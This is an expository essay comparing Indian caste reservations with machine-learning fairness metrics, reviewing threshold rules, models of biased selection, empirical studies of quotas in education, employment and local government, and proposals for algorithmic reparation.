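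Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics because they consider substantive equality the aim of European discrimination law. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* still accepts bias-preserving metrics where the truth is exactly known, as when a program predicts the result of a biopsy, or where a court has already found a disparity justified. These metrics remain legal for decisions in the European Union, but a company that uses one where it knows of unjustified inequality may have to defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) similarly describes demographic parity as justified where past data are likely to be prejudiced, as in hiring, lending and access to education.

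This seems to support reservations, but *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* also draws a distinction that counts against relying on them alone. It classes Northern Ireland's quota for equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant police recruits as positive action, which changes the outcome but can leave the selection procedure as it was. Substantive equality *of opportunity* requires a fairer procedure, such as one that gives less weight to recommendation letters. A reservation is like the police quota in this respect. If the entrance examination rewards expensive coaching, it will still do so after the college reserves 20 places, including among B's own applicants.

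### The case against group thresholds

Critics of the metrics reply that equalising a statistic can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel use data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so a judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. At that threshold, the judge detains a larger share of harmless black defendants than of harmless white ones.

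To equalise these error rates with the least overall harm, the judge would need thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints the figures the other way round, but its explanation makes sense only in this order.) The judge would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk, who should have gone free, and release black defendants with a 30% risk. Since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, much of the harm from those releases would fall on black communities.

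Worse predictions can also equalise error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of black defendants by replacing different risks with their average. The error rates became equal when the scores predicted reoffending barely better than chance. Calibrated scores can also ignore differences between people. If the college gave everyone in B a score of 0.3, the share of B that is qualified, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. But if the cutoff were above 0.3, nobody from B would win an open place, and the college would have to fill its reserved places by lot.

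These are good reasons not to write a single statistic into law, as a 2019 Idaho bill would have done by requiring equal error rates in pretrial tools. They are weaker reasons against reserving college places. In the Florida example, there is a correct threshold, set by weighing the harms of crime against those of detention, and the judge can release everyone below it. A college with 100 places and 1,000 applicants has to reject 900 of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards for different groups may be right when resources are limited, and that a diverse class may benefit all its students.

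In the expanded version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues test fairness metrics on a simulated college that admits 250,000 applicants. Its members want both a well-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but disagree about how to trade one against the other. For each of five fairness definitions based on cause and effect, the college could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse if it had not had to satisfy the definition. One definition, which barred race from influencing admission through its effect on schooling and test scores, forced the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their marks.

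A quota does well by this standard. For any given number of students from each group, the college gets the best-prepared class by taking the top scorers in each, as the vertical rule does. In the example with 100 places, no other selection by score that gives B 24 places would produce a better class. The critique of metrics is therefore partly an argument for quotas, or for some other rule that pursues diversity openly, but it does not show that reserving 20 places is better than reserving ten.

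Both quotas and group metrics still face an objection on behalf of individuals. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that every group metric ultimately relies on the logic of affirmative action, so people with the same score may get different decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the related objection that adjusting thresholds to a group's average neglects the interests of the individuals concerned. Both descriptions fit a reservation, since an applicant from A loses a place to a lower-scoring applicant from B solely because of group membership.

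Supporters of reservations have to accept and defend this departure from individual fairness. It is easier to defend for college places than for detention, because nobody is entitled to a particular place the way a harmless person is entitled to freedom. The first of the two papers also allows that wanting to balance access to education may justify the departure.

### Whether metrics are blind to history

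People who recommend reservations as a model often contrast them with fairness metrics, which they say deal only with distribution and ignore the past. Both parts of this contrast need qualifying.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy match metrics to theories of distributive justice, connecting demographic parity with a collective form of egalitarianism and equal opportunity with Rawls. Hertweck and colleagues think this is too simple, because most such theories concern what individuals should get, while the metrics compare groups. They argue that a metric measures how departures from a just distribution fall on different groups. Suppose justice required a place for every qualified applicant. If the college admitted on score alone, it would reject 310 of the 400 qualified applicants in A and 56 of the 60 in B. The equal opportunity metric shows that the shortfall is proportionally larger in B, but someone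 has to decide first that qualified people are the ones who deserve places.

The charge of blindness is more accurate. Fazelpour and Lipton call the usual metrics symmetric, meaning that swapping the groups' names doesn't change the result. In American higher education, demographic parity fails between white students and both Asian and black students. Asian students are ahead despite past discrimination, while black students are behind because of it. A metric that treats both gaps as the same fault doesn't help a university decide what to do about either. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that no single number can reflect power and social structure.

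Like demographic parity, the formula for a reservation makes no reference to history. A program that sets aside 20 places for a caste would run the same way if that caste were the Brahmins. Governments consider history when they decide which castes to list, and a designer could choose the groups for a parity check on the same grounds. The formal difference is that a reservation names the group it protects, while demographic parity protects whichever group has the lower selection rate.

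Tang, London and colleagues (2025) criticise both metrics and quotas in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. They use "social determinants" to mean conditions of a place or institution, such as school funding or pollution, that affect everyone there. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. A metric based only on race and sex would miss this difference.

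Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about quotas in a model with a rich and a poor region, where preparation depends on the region and not on the group. If the quota is large relative to the gap between the regions, a poor applicant outside the protected group must meet a higher standard than a rich applicant inside it. They conclude that this is less likely when the gap is wide, which they admit is counter-intuitive.

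That conclusion does not hold when each group has a single cutoff, as it usually does in India. Suppose 600 of group A's 800 applicants and 50 of group B's 200 live in a rich region, where scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, and nobody in the poor region scores above 50. If 80 places go to A and 20 to B, the cutoff is about 93 for A and 80 for B. A poor applicant from A then needs a score about 13 points higher than a rich applicant from B does, and nobody from the poor region gets in. If the regions had equal schools, both groups would have the same cutoff. The theorem gives conditions under which the burden is certain, but the burden can still occur when the gap is wide.

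A proposed remedy, *Social Determinant Parity*, compares outcomes between deprived and better-off areas as well as between groups. An Indian college could use it to check whether its reserved places all go to people from a few cities. It could not replace caste, because the model deliberately leaves out discrimination within a region or a school, and a Dalit hamlet may be a few hundred metres from the dominant caste's houses.

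### A test based on a world without injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes judging evidence partly by whether its value depends on injustice. It compares a program that sends police to areas with many past crimes to one that responds to crimes caught on evenly placed cameras. Both may send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods. But camera footage would still be good evidence of a crime in a just society, while past crime figures would lose much of their value if segregation and neglect had not concentrated crime.

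Applying the test means working out how a piece of evidence comes to predict an outcome, whether an injustice is part of that mechanism, and whether the prediction would hold without the injustice. If it would not, officials should be more cautious about using the evidence to punish or burden anyone. When the evidence would be used to help people, the injustice is an additional reason to act on it.

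This gives the college a way to examine the score itself. A low mathematics mark predicts trouble in an engineering course because the course uses mathematics. It would still do so in a just society, even if far fewer people from B had low marks. Loi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a drug that works less well in people with diabetes, although poverty helps to cause diabetes. But suppose the program also learns that students from one district often drop out, and the reason is that caste exclusion has left their families too poor to pay for a room. The college should hesitate to reject applicants on that evidence, and it has a strong reason to offer them free rooms.

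Caste membership is evidence of disadvantage only because of past and present injustice, so using it to give people support fits the test well. A reserved place is a harder case, because it supports one applicant by turning another away. The test can help a college decide which evidence to use and for what, but not how many places to reserve.

### Where to put the quota in an automated system

Fazelpour and Lipton list three points at which engineers intervene to make a program fairer: the data before training, the learning process, and the thresholds applied afterwards. Engineers could in principle apply a quota at any of these points.

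*Before training*, the college could give more weight to past students from B who finished the degree, or change some of the recorded outcomes. This might correct a record known to be biased, but it does not guarantee B any particular number of places, because that also depends on who applies this year.

*During training*, it could penalise the program for a gap between the groups:

minimise E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] + λ × (difference in selection rates)

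The first term is the expected loss from mistakes, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to close the gap. If λ is small, the program may leave B a few places short to improve accuracy. Indian law does not permit this. According to Aygün and Turhan, *Indra Sawhney* makes reservations "hard" constraints, so a college can't give an SC place to someone else merely to raise the average mark.

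Training of this kind has a further problem if the program may not use the group label when it makes decisions. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real data on graduate admissions in computer science. A program that had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender gave extra credit for subfields that attracted many women, such as human–computer interaction. This put women who applied in machine learning, the subfield with the fewest women, at a disadvantage. An Indian program trained to select more Dalits without using caste might favour certain villages and surnames. It would then help some people who have no right to a reserved place and pass over Dalits from city schools.

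*At the final selection*, the college leaves the scores alone and applies two cutoffs:

select an applicant if R ≥ t, or if the applicant belongs to B and R ≥ t_B

R is the applicant's score, and t and t_B are the scores at which the open and reserved places run out.

Separate cutoffs for each category match Indian law best, because the vertical rule needs only each applicant's score and category. The number of reserved places is exact, a rejected applicant can check the result, and the college can rerun the selection after a court corrects someone's category. If the legal share changes, no model has to be retrained. Corbett-Davies and Goel report a proof that separate cutoffs achieve demographic parity with the smallest loss of utility, and the same reasoning applies to a fixed number of places.

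A college that chooses this method should make sure that nobody has already adjusted the scores to equalise selection rates. Suppose a supplier has built demographic parity into the scores without telling the college. B would win 16 of the 80 open places instead of four, and the 20 reserved places would bring its total to 36. The college would unknowingly have applied two remedies, and it would have broken the legal requirement that open places go to the highest scorers.

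## Merit and the measured effects of quotas

The most common objection to reservations is that they sacrifice merit. In full, it runs:

1. Examination scores measure ability.
2. Places should go to the ablest applicants.
3. A quota admits people with lower scores than some of those it turns away.
4. Therefore, quotas waste talent.

Step 3 is usually true, and the gaps can be large. *Affirmative action in education* (Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan, 2009) estimated that the lowest successful scores in one state's 1996 engineering admissions were 182 out of 900 for SCs, 419 for OBCs and between 480 and 490 for upper-caste applicants. But the conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that the people a quota admits achieve less than the people it displaces would have. Researchers have tested this premise in colleges, the railways and government.

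### The Supreme Court's account of merit

In *Neil Aurelio Nunes v. Union of India*, doctors challenged the 27% OBC quota in nationally allocated places for postgraduate medical training. They argued that a quota would harm the national interest because such training requires the most skilled candidates. The Supreme Court of India (2022) rejected the argument and disputed the first two steps of the objection.

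On step 1, the judges adopted Galanter's analysis of what examination success requires: money for schooling and free time, social resources such as contacts and advice, and the candidate's own ability and hard work. Only the last is the candidate's own doing. The court accepted that examinations are a convenient way to allocate places, but said they show at best present competence, not potential. It quoted the sociologist Satish Deshpande, who pointed out that a would-be civil servant may sit papers in geology and philosophy, which have at most an indirect link to running a district.

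This weakens step 1 but doesn't refute it, because a low mark can still be an accurate sign that an applicant knows little chemistry. Whether that should count against her depends on how much of the gap the course can close.

India's Supreme Court has treated merit as a means to things society values, including equality. It had earlier held that a doctor's commitment to the poor was part of merit. That ruling is a good reason to ask what applicants should be good at, but a weaker reason for a caste quota, because the quota does not select for commitment. A college that wanted doctors for poor districts could ask applicants to agree to work there.

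Article 335 of the Constitution requires governments to consider the claims of SCs and STs to public posts, "consistently with the maintenance of efficiency of administration". It does not mention OBCs or college places. In *State of Kerala v. N.M. Thomas* (1976), Chief Justice Ray treated efficiency as a minimum requirement, which a minimum mark could satisfy. A government could therefore prefer SC and ST candidates who met it, even if other candidates would be more efficient. An amendment in 2000 allowed lower qualifying marks for SCs and STs in promotions.

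In *B.K. Pavithra v. Union of India* (2019), the court went further and treated the representation of different communities as part of efficiency. That may make the clause too easy to satisfy, since an office could count as more efficient even if it processed fewer pensions.

### A model of biased scores

If scores understate one group's ability, a quota can raise the average ability of the people selected. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, modelled this with a committee that judges applicants from group A correctly but scores everyone in group B at their true ability divided by a fixed number, β.

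Suppose a committee must choose two of four applicants. The three from A have true abilities of 10, 8 and 6, and the one from B has 9. If β is 1.5, the committee gives the applicant from B a score of 6 and chooses the two from A with 10 and 8, for a total ability of 18. A rule that guarantees one place to B replaces the 8 with the 9 and raises the total to 19. But if the applicant from B has a true ability of 7, the same rule lowers the total from 18 to 17.

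Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when the guarantee helps on average, for two places and a large number of applicants. They assumed that abilities in both groups follow the same power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest:

P(ability ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ)

A smaller δ makes the best people stand out more. Let α be the size of group B relative to group A. For any given α and δ, the guarantee raises the expected total only if β is above some threshold, and for some values no bias is large enough. With δ = 1, their formula gives these thresholds:

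| Size of group B relative to A | Bias needed for the guarantee to help |
|---|---|
| Equal | β above about 1.85 |
| Half | β above about 2.9 |
| A quarter or less | None is enough |

The last row is easiest to understand if the committee is so biased that it never chooses anyone from B. The guarantee then replaces the second-best person in A with the best in B. When δ is 1, the second-best in A is on average half as good as the best in A. The best person in B, which is a quarter of A's size, is also half as good on average, so the exchange gains nothing. This test is severe because it reserves half the places for a fifth of the applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if guaranteeing one place helps with a given total number of places, it still helps when that total rises by one.

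The model assumes that the groups are equally able and that the committee marks down everyone in B by the same factor. These assumptions fit a prejudiced interview panel better than a machine-marked examination after 12 years of unequal schooling. Even for the panel, correcting the scores would be a better remedy than a quota. Anyone who knew that β was 1.5 could multiply B's scores by 1.5 and choose correctly in both examples. The case for a quota is that committees often can't or won't make this correction.

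Later work applied the model to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) shows that separate minimums for each group recover only part of the ability lost to bias, while minimums for the overlaps between groups can recover nearly all of it. For example, a panel that marks Dalit women down for both caste and gender could meet the Dalit minimum with men and the women's minimum with upper-caste women.

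### What students gained and lost

To study engineering admissions, Bertrand and colleagues looked for 1,984 households of people who had taken the 1996 entrance examination, and interviewed 721 of those households between 2004 and 2006. They compared applicants just above and below the cutoff for their caste category. This comparison is more informative than following graduates alone because it includes people who missed a place.

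Attending engineering college raised the incomes of SC and OBC applicants by roughly 5,500 to 6,200 rupees a month. This is strong evidence against the claim that the places were wasted on them. The gain for upper-caste applicants was larger, at about 9,000 to 13,000 rupees, so transferring places from them to SC and OBC applicants appears to have reduced total income. However, when Bertrand and colleagues compared only the applicants closest to the cutoffs, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether it did.

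The difference in rupees also overstates the difference to the families. The parents of students whom the quota displaced earned about 14,100 rupees a month, and the parents of those who replaced them earned about 8,300. As a share of parents' income, the gain was 67–74% for the lower-caste students and 64–92% for the upper-caste ones. A smaller gain in pay also doesn't prove a smaller gain in skill, because employers' prejudice may be part of the reason fewer of the lower-caste students found engineering jobs.

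A second study, *Does Affirmative Action Work?* (Bagde, Epple and Taylor, 2016), covered more than 200 engineering colleges that applied the same quotas for disadvantaged castes and for women. It found that the quotas increased college attendance among the targeted students, especially at better colleges, with no sign of academic harm in the first year.

Evidence from elite colleges is less encouraging. Frisancho and Krishna, in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education in India*, followed the 2008 graduating class of one elite engineering institution. SC and ST students fell further behind their classmates as the course went on, and those who got into the most selective subjects because of the quota earned less than they would have in less selective ones. Gupta, Munshi and Singh (2026), in *Caste and Meritocracy in India*, cite figures showing that only 36% of students admitted under reservations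 in 1965–66 finished their degrees. At the Indian Institutes of Technology in the 1980s, 84% of SC and ST students graduated, against 94% of others.

These results are compatible, because a student can finish near the bottom of an engineering class and still earn more than she would have without attending. But the finding about selective subjects suggests that some students would have done better with a different reserved place, or with more teaching in the one they had.

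If quotas are meant to repair past harm, the gain to beneficiaries matters most, since a remedy that leaves them no better off repairs little. The larger loss to displaced students matters more to someone who defends quotas as good for society as a whole.

### Output in the railways and the civil service

In *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?*, Deshpande and Weisskopf (2014) studied Indian Railways, which employed about 1.5 million people at the time. They collected data on eight of its nine regional zones from 1980 to 2002, or 184 yearly observations. For each zone and year, they estimated how much passenger and freight traffic the railway produced from its staff, equipment and fuel. They then asked whether productivity was lower where SC and ST employees held more of the jobs.

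The most useful comparison is in the top two grades, where nearly all SC and ST staff got their posts through reservations. A higher share of SC and ST staff in these grades was never associated with significantly lower productivity, and in some analyses it was associated with higher productivity. The strongest result was a correlation of 0.24 between this share and productivity growth, after excluding one zone and about a dozen observations with doubtful figures.

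These employees were not assigned to zones at random, and a well-run zone might both perform better and fill more of its reserved posts. Deshpande and Weisskopf reply that managers had little control over who joined their zones, because that depended mostly on national examinations, vacancies and transfers. This makes a large hidden loss of productivity unlikely, but the study cannot show that reservations raised productivity.

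In *Does Affirmative Action Worsen Bureaucratic Performance?*, Bhavnani and Lee (2019) compared officials in the Indian Administrative Service, the elite corps that runs India's districts. They measured how well each official's district carried out a national programme that offers paid work to rural households. Officials recruited through quotas did no worse than others. In a later article, Bhavnani and Lee found that officials from disadvantaged groups who would have qualified without a quota did better than others with similar scores. The biased-score model predicts this result if examinations understate those groups' ability.

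Both studies concern people who had met a minimum standard and then received training and years of experience, so they provide little evidence about a surgeon's first year. Lost output would count heavily against a quota meant to promote general welfare, but less against one meant to repair past wrongs.

### Quotas for elected leaders

The best-designed experiments concern village councils, because many states choose at random, or by rotation, which councils must have a leader from a particular group. The earliest studied quotas for women. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, some of which had to have a woman as leader. Women leaders invested more in what women in their area had asked for, which in both states included drinking water.

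Caste quotas have had less consistent effects. In *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (2013), Dunning and Nilekani compared similar councils in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar with and without a presidency reserved for an SC or ST member. They found that the quotas did little to direct benefits to those groups. They argue that this is because parties include several castes, and a president who depends on a party rewards its supporters, whatever their caste. Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale (2020) found much larger effects in areas where the law reserves council posts for Scheduled Tribes. These quotas gave STs considerably more work under the rural employment programme. The losses fell on relatively privileged groups, not on other minorities, and the programme performed no worse overall.

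In state legislatures, where Scheduled Caste (SC) voters are usually a minority in the reserved constituencies, the effects are also small. Owens, Upward and Vinod (2026), in *From quotas to classrooms*, compared constituencies whose SC population was just large enough for reservation with others that narrowly missed it. They found no difference in overall development in 2001 or 2011. But after a 2010 law required private schools to offer a quarter of their primary places free to poor and minority children, private enrolment was 1.6 percentage points higher in reserved constituencies, and 0.8 points higher for SC children. Representatives of reserved constituencies were also more often women and younger, so caste may not fully explain the difference.

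Ahmed (2025), in *From Reservation to Transformation*, found more positive effects. He used the 2008 redrawing of constituencies to study villages, and found that reservation substantially increased SC school enrolment and the number and size of SC-owned firms. The two studies measure different things, and a rise in SC-owned firms might not show up in figures for a whole constituency.

Quotas need not lower the quality of politicians either. Bhavnani, Huidobro and Prillaman's *Does Affirmative Action Worsen Quality?* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Discrimination in schooling lowers the qualifications of candidates from an excluded group. But if parties and voters discriminate by demanding more of these candidates than of others, the ones who get through will be unusually good. The net effect on qualifications depends on which kind is stronger.

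### Who within the groups gained

Reservations have mostly helped people who were poorer than those they displaced but better off than most of their own caste. Bertrand and colleagues studied lower-caste applicants whose family income was about four times the average for such groups in the state. Among them, the better-off gained most from engineering college, and the poorer ones gained very little. The creamy layer rule would exclude some of the richer OBC applicants, but it would not make the degree more valuable to the poorer ones.

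The caste quotas also reduced the number of women. Women made up 27% of the displaced students and 16% of their replacements, assuming that half of the applicants offered a place accept it. Cassan's *Affirmative action, education and gender* found a similar pattern in schooling. After a 1976 law removed geographical restrictions on many castes, literacy and secondary schooling rose among the men who gained SC status, but not among the women.

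National surveys show SCs and STs catching up with everyone else. These are the average years of education that Gupta and colleagues report for people aged 15 and over:

| | SC and ST | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1987 | 2.85 | 5.50 | 2.65 |
| Men, 2011 | 7.05 | 8.76 | 1.71 |
| Women, 1987 | 1.23 | 3.00 | 1.77 |
| Women, 2011 | 5.01 | 6.51 | 1.50 |

The gap shrank by 35% among men and 15% among women. Quotas are one possible cause. Gupta and colleagues also consider caste networks, through which members help one another find work and start businesses. Sons of Muslim families, most of whom had no access to the SC and ST quotas, became less upwardly mobile over a similar period. This is consistent with quotas having had an effect, but Muslims also differ from SCs and STs in other ways.

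Progress has been very uneven among the Scheduled Castes. Between 1961 and 2001, literacy rose from under 20% to 75% among the Mahars of Maharashtra, Ambedkar's caste, but only from 2.7% to 8.7% among the Musahars of northern India. The Mahars' success counts as partial repair if the claim to repair belongs to the Scheduled Castes as a single group, but if it belongs to each caste or person, the Musahars have received almost nothing.

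### Whether prejudice changed

Untouchability harmed Dalits' social standing as well as their incomes, so better treatment by others would itself repair some of the harm. Researchers have studied this outcome less than any other.

The clearest evidence again comes from quotas for women. For *Powerful Women* (2009), Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues played recordings of the same political speech, read by a man or a woman, to villagers in West Bengal. Men in villages that had never had a woman leader rated the speech lower when a woman read it. This bias disappeared in villages where a quota had produced a woman leader, although men still said they preferred male leaders. Women were also more likely to win unreserved seats after two rounds of quotas.

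For caste, Simon Chauchard's *Can Descriptive Representation Change Beliefs about a Stigmatized Group?* (2014) surveyed villagers in Rajasthan. Having had an SC council leader did little to improve other castes' stereotypes of SCs, but it changed what villagers thought was acceptable and made them less inclined to treat SCs with open hostility. A Dalit family benefits from being able to use the village well even if its neighbours still hold those stereotypes.

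Critics often say that quotas provoke resentment. In an earlier version of their engineering study, Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2008) found no evidence that upper-caste applicants who narrowly lost a place because of the quota became more hostile to lower castes. This finding doesn't rule out resentment among students who see quotas as a threat before they apply, and the protests of 1990 and 2006 suggest that there was a lot of it.

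### Models of long-run effects

No field study can follow a quota for several generations, so economists and computer scientists have built models to explore what might happen over that time. The results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), assumed two groups with equal ability. Workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. Suppose promotion is worth 100,000 rupees. The value of training is that sum multiplied by the difference training makes to the chance of passing the test, as in these invented figures:

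| Employer's standard | Trained workers who pass | Untrained workers who pass | Value of training (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 10% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 50,000 |
| Very lenient | 98% | 80% | 18,000 |

If an employer believes that few members of a group train, it will hold them to a very strict standard. Few of them then find training worthwhile, which confirms the belief. A quota forces the employer to lower the standard. If the employer lowers it to a moderate one, many more members of the group train, the stereotype disappears and the quota is no longer needed. But if the employer has to adopt a very lenient standard to fill the quota, most of them still have little reason to train and the stereotype survives, an outcome Coate and Loury called "patronizing".

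Indian reservations differ from the model in that SC applicants compete with one another for a fixed number of places, so a low cutoff doesn't guarantee anyone a pass, and extra preparation still improves an applicant's chances. Cassan's finding that SC status increased men's schooling is also evidence against the patronising outcome, although scholarships that came with the status may explain some of the increase. Hu and Chen, in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018), later modelled a quota that applies only to temporary first jobs. Requiring employers to hire groups equally into these jobs lets workers build a reputation. In the model, employers can then hire for permanent jobs without a quota, and the groups end up equal.

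A different danger is that people receive an opportunity they are not ready for. Liu, Dean and colleagues analysed this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In one of their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan therefore helps the average borrower only if p is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank will lend only when p is above 80%. A fairness constraint that lowers the threshold to 70% helps the people it adds, because a borrower at that threshold can expect to gain 7.5 points. Lowering it to 50% harms some of them, because a borrower at that threshold can expect to lose 37.5 points.

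The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a loan changes nothing except the borrower's score. A college may teach a student what she lacked on arrival, so admission itself may change her chance of success. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to repeated decisions that change how qualified each group is. The same fairness constraint could narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people responded to being accepted or rejected. A college therefore needs to find out whether marginal students graduate and what they owe if they don't.

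Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, also consider how admissions affect the students' children. They found that a society that cares only about total achievement can do best by choosing a poorer applicant over a slightly stronger rich one. For example, suppose a rich applicant has an 80% chance of succeeding at college and a poor one 70%. The rich applicant's child has a 50% chance of succeeding in any case, while the poor applicant's child has a 50% chance if the parent succeeds and 20% otherwise. Admitting the poor applicant lowers the admitted student's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but raises the chance for the poor applicant's child from 20% to 41%.

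| Who gets the place | Parent's expected success | Rich family's child | Poor family's child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich applicant | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Poor applicant | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.61 |

The poor applicant is the better choice as long as her own chance of success is above about 62%. This preference can be temporary or permanent, depending on the details of the model. Like Rawls's difference principle, however, it is based on income, not caste. It also assumes that success at college raises a poor family's income, which is in doubt because Bertrand and colleagues found only very small gains among poorer lower-caste students.

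Making selections can also change the selectors' bias. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to a panel that sees how well its choices perform and adjusts its bias. A guaranteed place for group B speeds up this learning, because a panel that picks no one from the group can't discover that it has underrated them. The West Bengal experiment fits this prediction, since men there stopped underrating women leaders after having one. The Rajasthan results fit it less well, because villagers there kept most of their stereotypes after seeing an SC leader at work.

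## Repairing harm by means other than quotas

A reservation can raise a Dalit student's income without anyone admitting that Dalits were wronged. But for an automated system to provide restorative justice in the strict sense, someone must acknowledge the harm and answer for it, and the people harmed must have a say and accept the remedy.

### What software can do and what needs an institution

Robert, Pierce and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations*, describe restorative justice at work as a meeting after which the offender returns to the group, often with the victim's forgiveness. They found restorative justice largely missing from 25 papers on designing fair AI for organisations. Their own example of it leaves out the meeting. A woman paid less than comparable colleagues gets a rise and back pay, which is reparative in the terms used here, since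 her employer could arrange both without speaking to her.

The Indian organisation Enfold uses restorative methods in cases of child sexual abuse and with children accused of crimes. The Third Eye's *Could a real apology serve justice more than a prison sentence?* reports that Enfold's facilitators require both sides to consent and the person who caused the harm to take responsibility. Someone else therefore has to settle any dispute about the facts first. During the pandemic, Enfold's team switched from running discussion circles to handing out rations because people had more urgent needs. The Third Eye considers the process "far from possible" for caste-based crimes.

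| Requirement | What a program can do | What needs an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged harm | Rerun old decisions to find the errors | Admit them with authority |
| Responsible party | Record which rule and data produced each decision | Decide who must answer for it |
| Voice | Keep a case open until a hearing has taken place | Hold a hearing where people can speak safely |
| Accepted remedy | Make the agreed payments and apply the agreed rules | Negotiate them and respect a refusal |

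The third and fourth requirements can be written as a condition:

close a case only if H = 1 and C = 1

H is 1 if the hearing took place, and C is 1 if the person harmed accepted the remedy. A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but it cannot determine whether a labourer accepted freely or because his employer was in the room.

### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) propose using algorithms to redress inequality, and abandoning them where they cannot. They argue that the usual fairness methods assume that society rewards merit, and then try to remove some remaining bias. Their alternative draws on intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages based on traits such as race and gender combine and cannot be understood separately.

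One of their examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The company removed gender from the data but trained the tool on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce. The tool learned to give lower scores to applicants from women's colleges, and Amazon eventually retired it. A reparative version would explicitly include gender, give more weight to applications from women, trans and non-binary people, and adjust for race, age and disability as well. If Amazon could not build such a version, it should not use machine learning to hire.

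The extra weight resembles the points for individual disadvantage that Satish Deshpande and Yadav proposed for Indian colleges. It would help future applicants but not the women the original tool had marked down. Amazon could also apply it without apologizing to those women or talking with any of them.

Davis, Williams and Yang deliberately drop the requirement to identify a responsible party. They write that legal claims for reparation usually need identifiable culprits and victims, whereas structural oppression works through institutions, language and everyday habits. Ho and Xiang argue instead that an organisation should correct only the bias it can trace to itself. The first approach covers far more wrongs but doesn't specify who owes the remedy.

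Their proposals for building such systems are closer to restorative justice. They want affected communities to help design the tools, and cite Data for Black Lives, an American group that was reportedly training former prisoners in data science so they could help reform criminal justice. They also want librarians and archivists to help decide which data to collect and which to leave out. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the argument into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

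### The cost of reversing a mortgage refusal

*Beyond Fairness* (So et al., 2022) works out a reparative use of algorithms in much more detail, to address the harm done by redlining. In the late 1930s, a US government agency graded neighbourhoods from A to D for lending risk, and the areas where black people and immigrants lived typically got a D. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) then refused to insure mortgages in those areas, which kept many black families from building wealth through their homes.

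So and colleagues first compared D-graded neighbourhoods with better-graded ones nearby, using the old maps and census records from 1940 onwards. Homes in the D-graded areas were always worth less, and in the 1940s their ten-year return was 16 to 20 percentage points lower. The maps may not have caused the whole difference, since historical data are scarce and the neighbourhoods may have differed in other ways. The researchers treat the grades as evidence of how officials and estate agents saw these areas.

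They then trained a model on 2020 mortgage records to predict who would get a prime loan, one without the high interest charged to risky borrowers. The model did not use race. For each black applicant it refused, they looked for financial help that would reverse the decision. With X for the application, R for the model's score, t for the threshold and Δ for the change in the applicant's finances, the task is roughly:

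minimise the cost of Δ, subject to R(X + Δ) ≥ t

The government changes the applicant's finances and leaves the lending rule the same. Suppose someone wants to borrow $85,000 to buy a $100,000 home. If the lender would accept a loan of 80% of the home's value, a $5,000 grant is enough. Help with monthly debt payments can work the same way.

| | Conventional loans | FHA-backed loans |
|---|---|---|
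| Black applicants refused a prime loan by the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that financial help could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total down-payment help | $891 million | None would work |
| Total help with debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |

For conventional loans, So and colleagues report that the average refused applicant needs $41,256 towards the down payment and $205 a month towards debts. Their totals make sense only if these averages describe different people, with about 21,600 needing help with the down payment and 17,600 needing help with debts.

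They also tested a real programme. Evanston, a city near Chicago, offered $25,000 for housing costs to black people who had lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors had. If applicants in the surrounding county had put that sum towards their down payments, it would have reversed only 500 of 1,843 refusals of conventional loans, or 27%.

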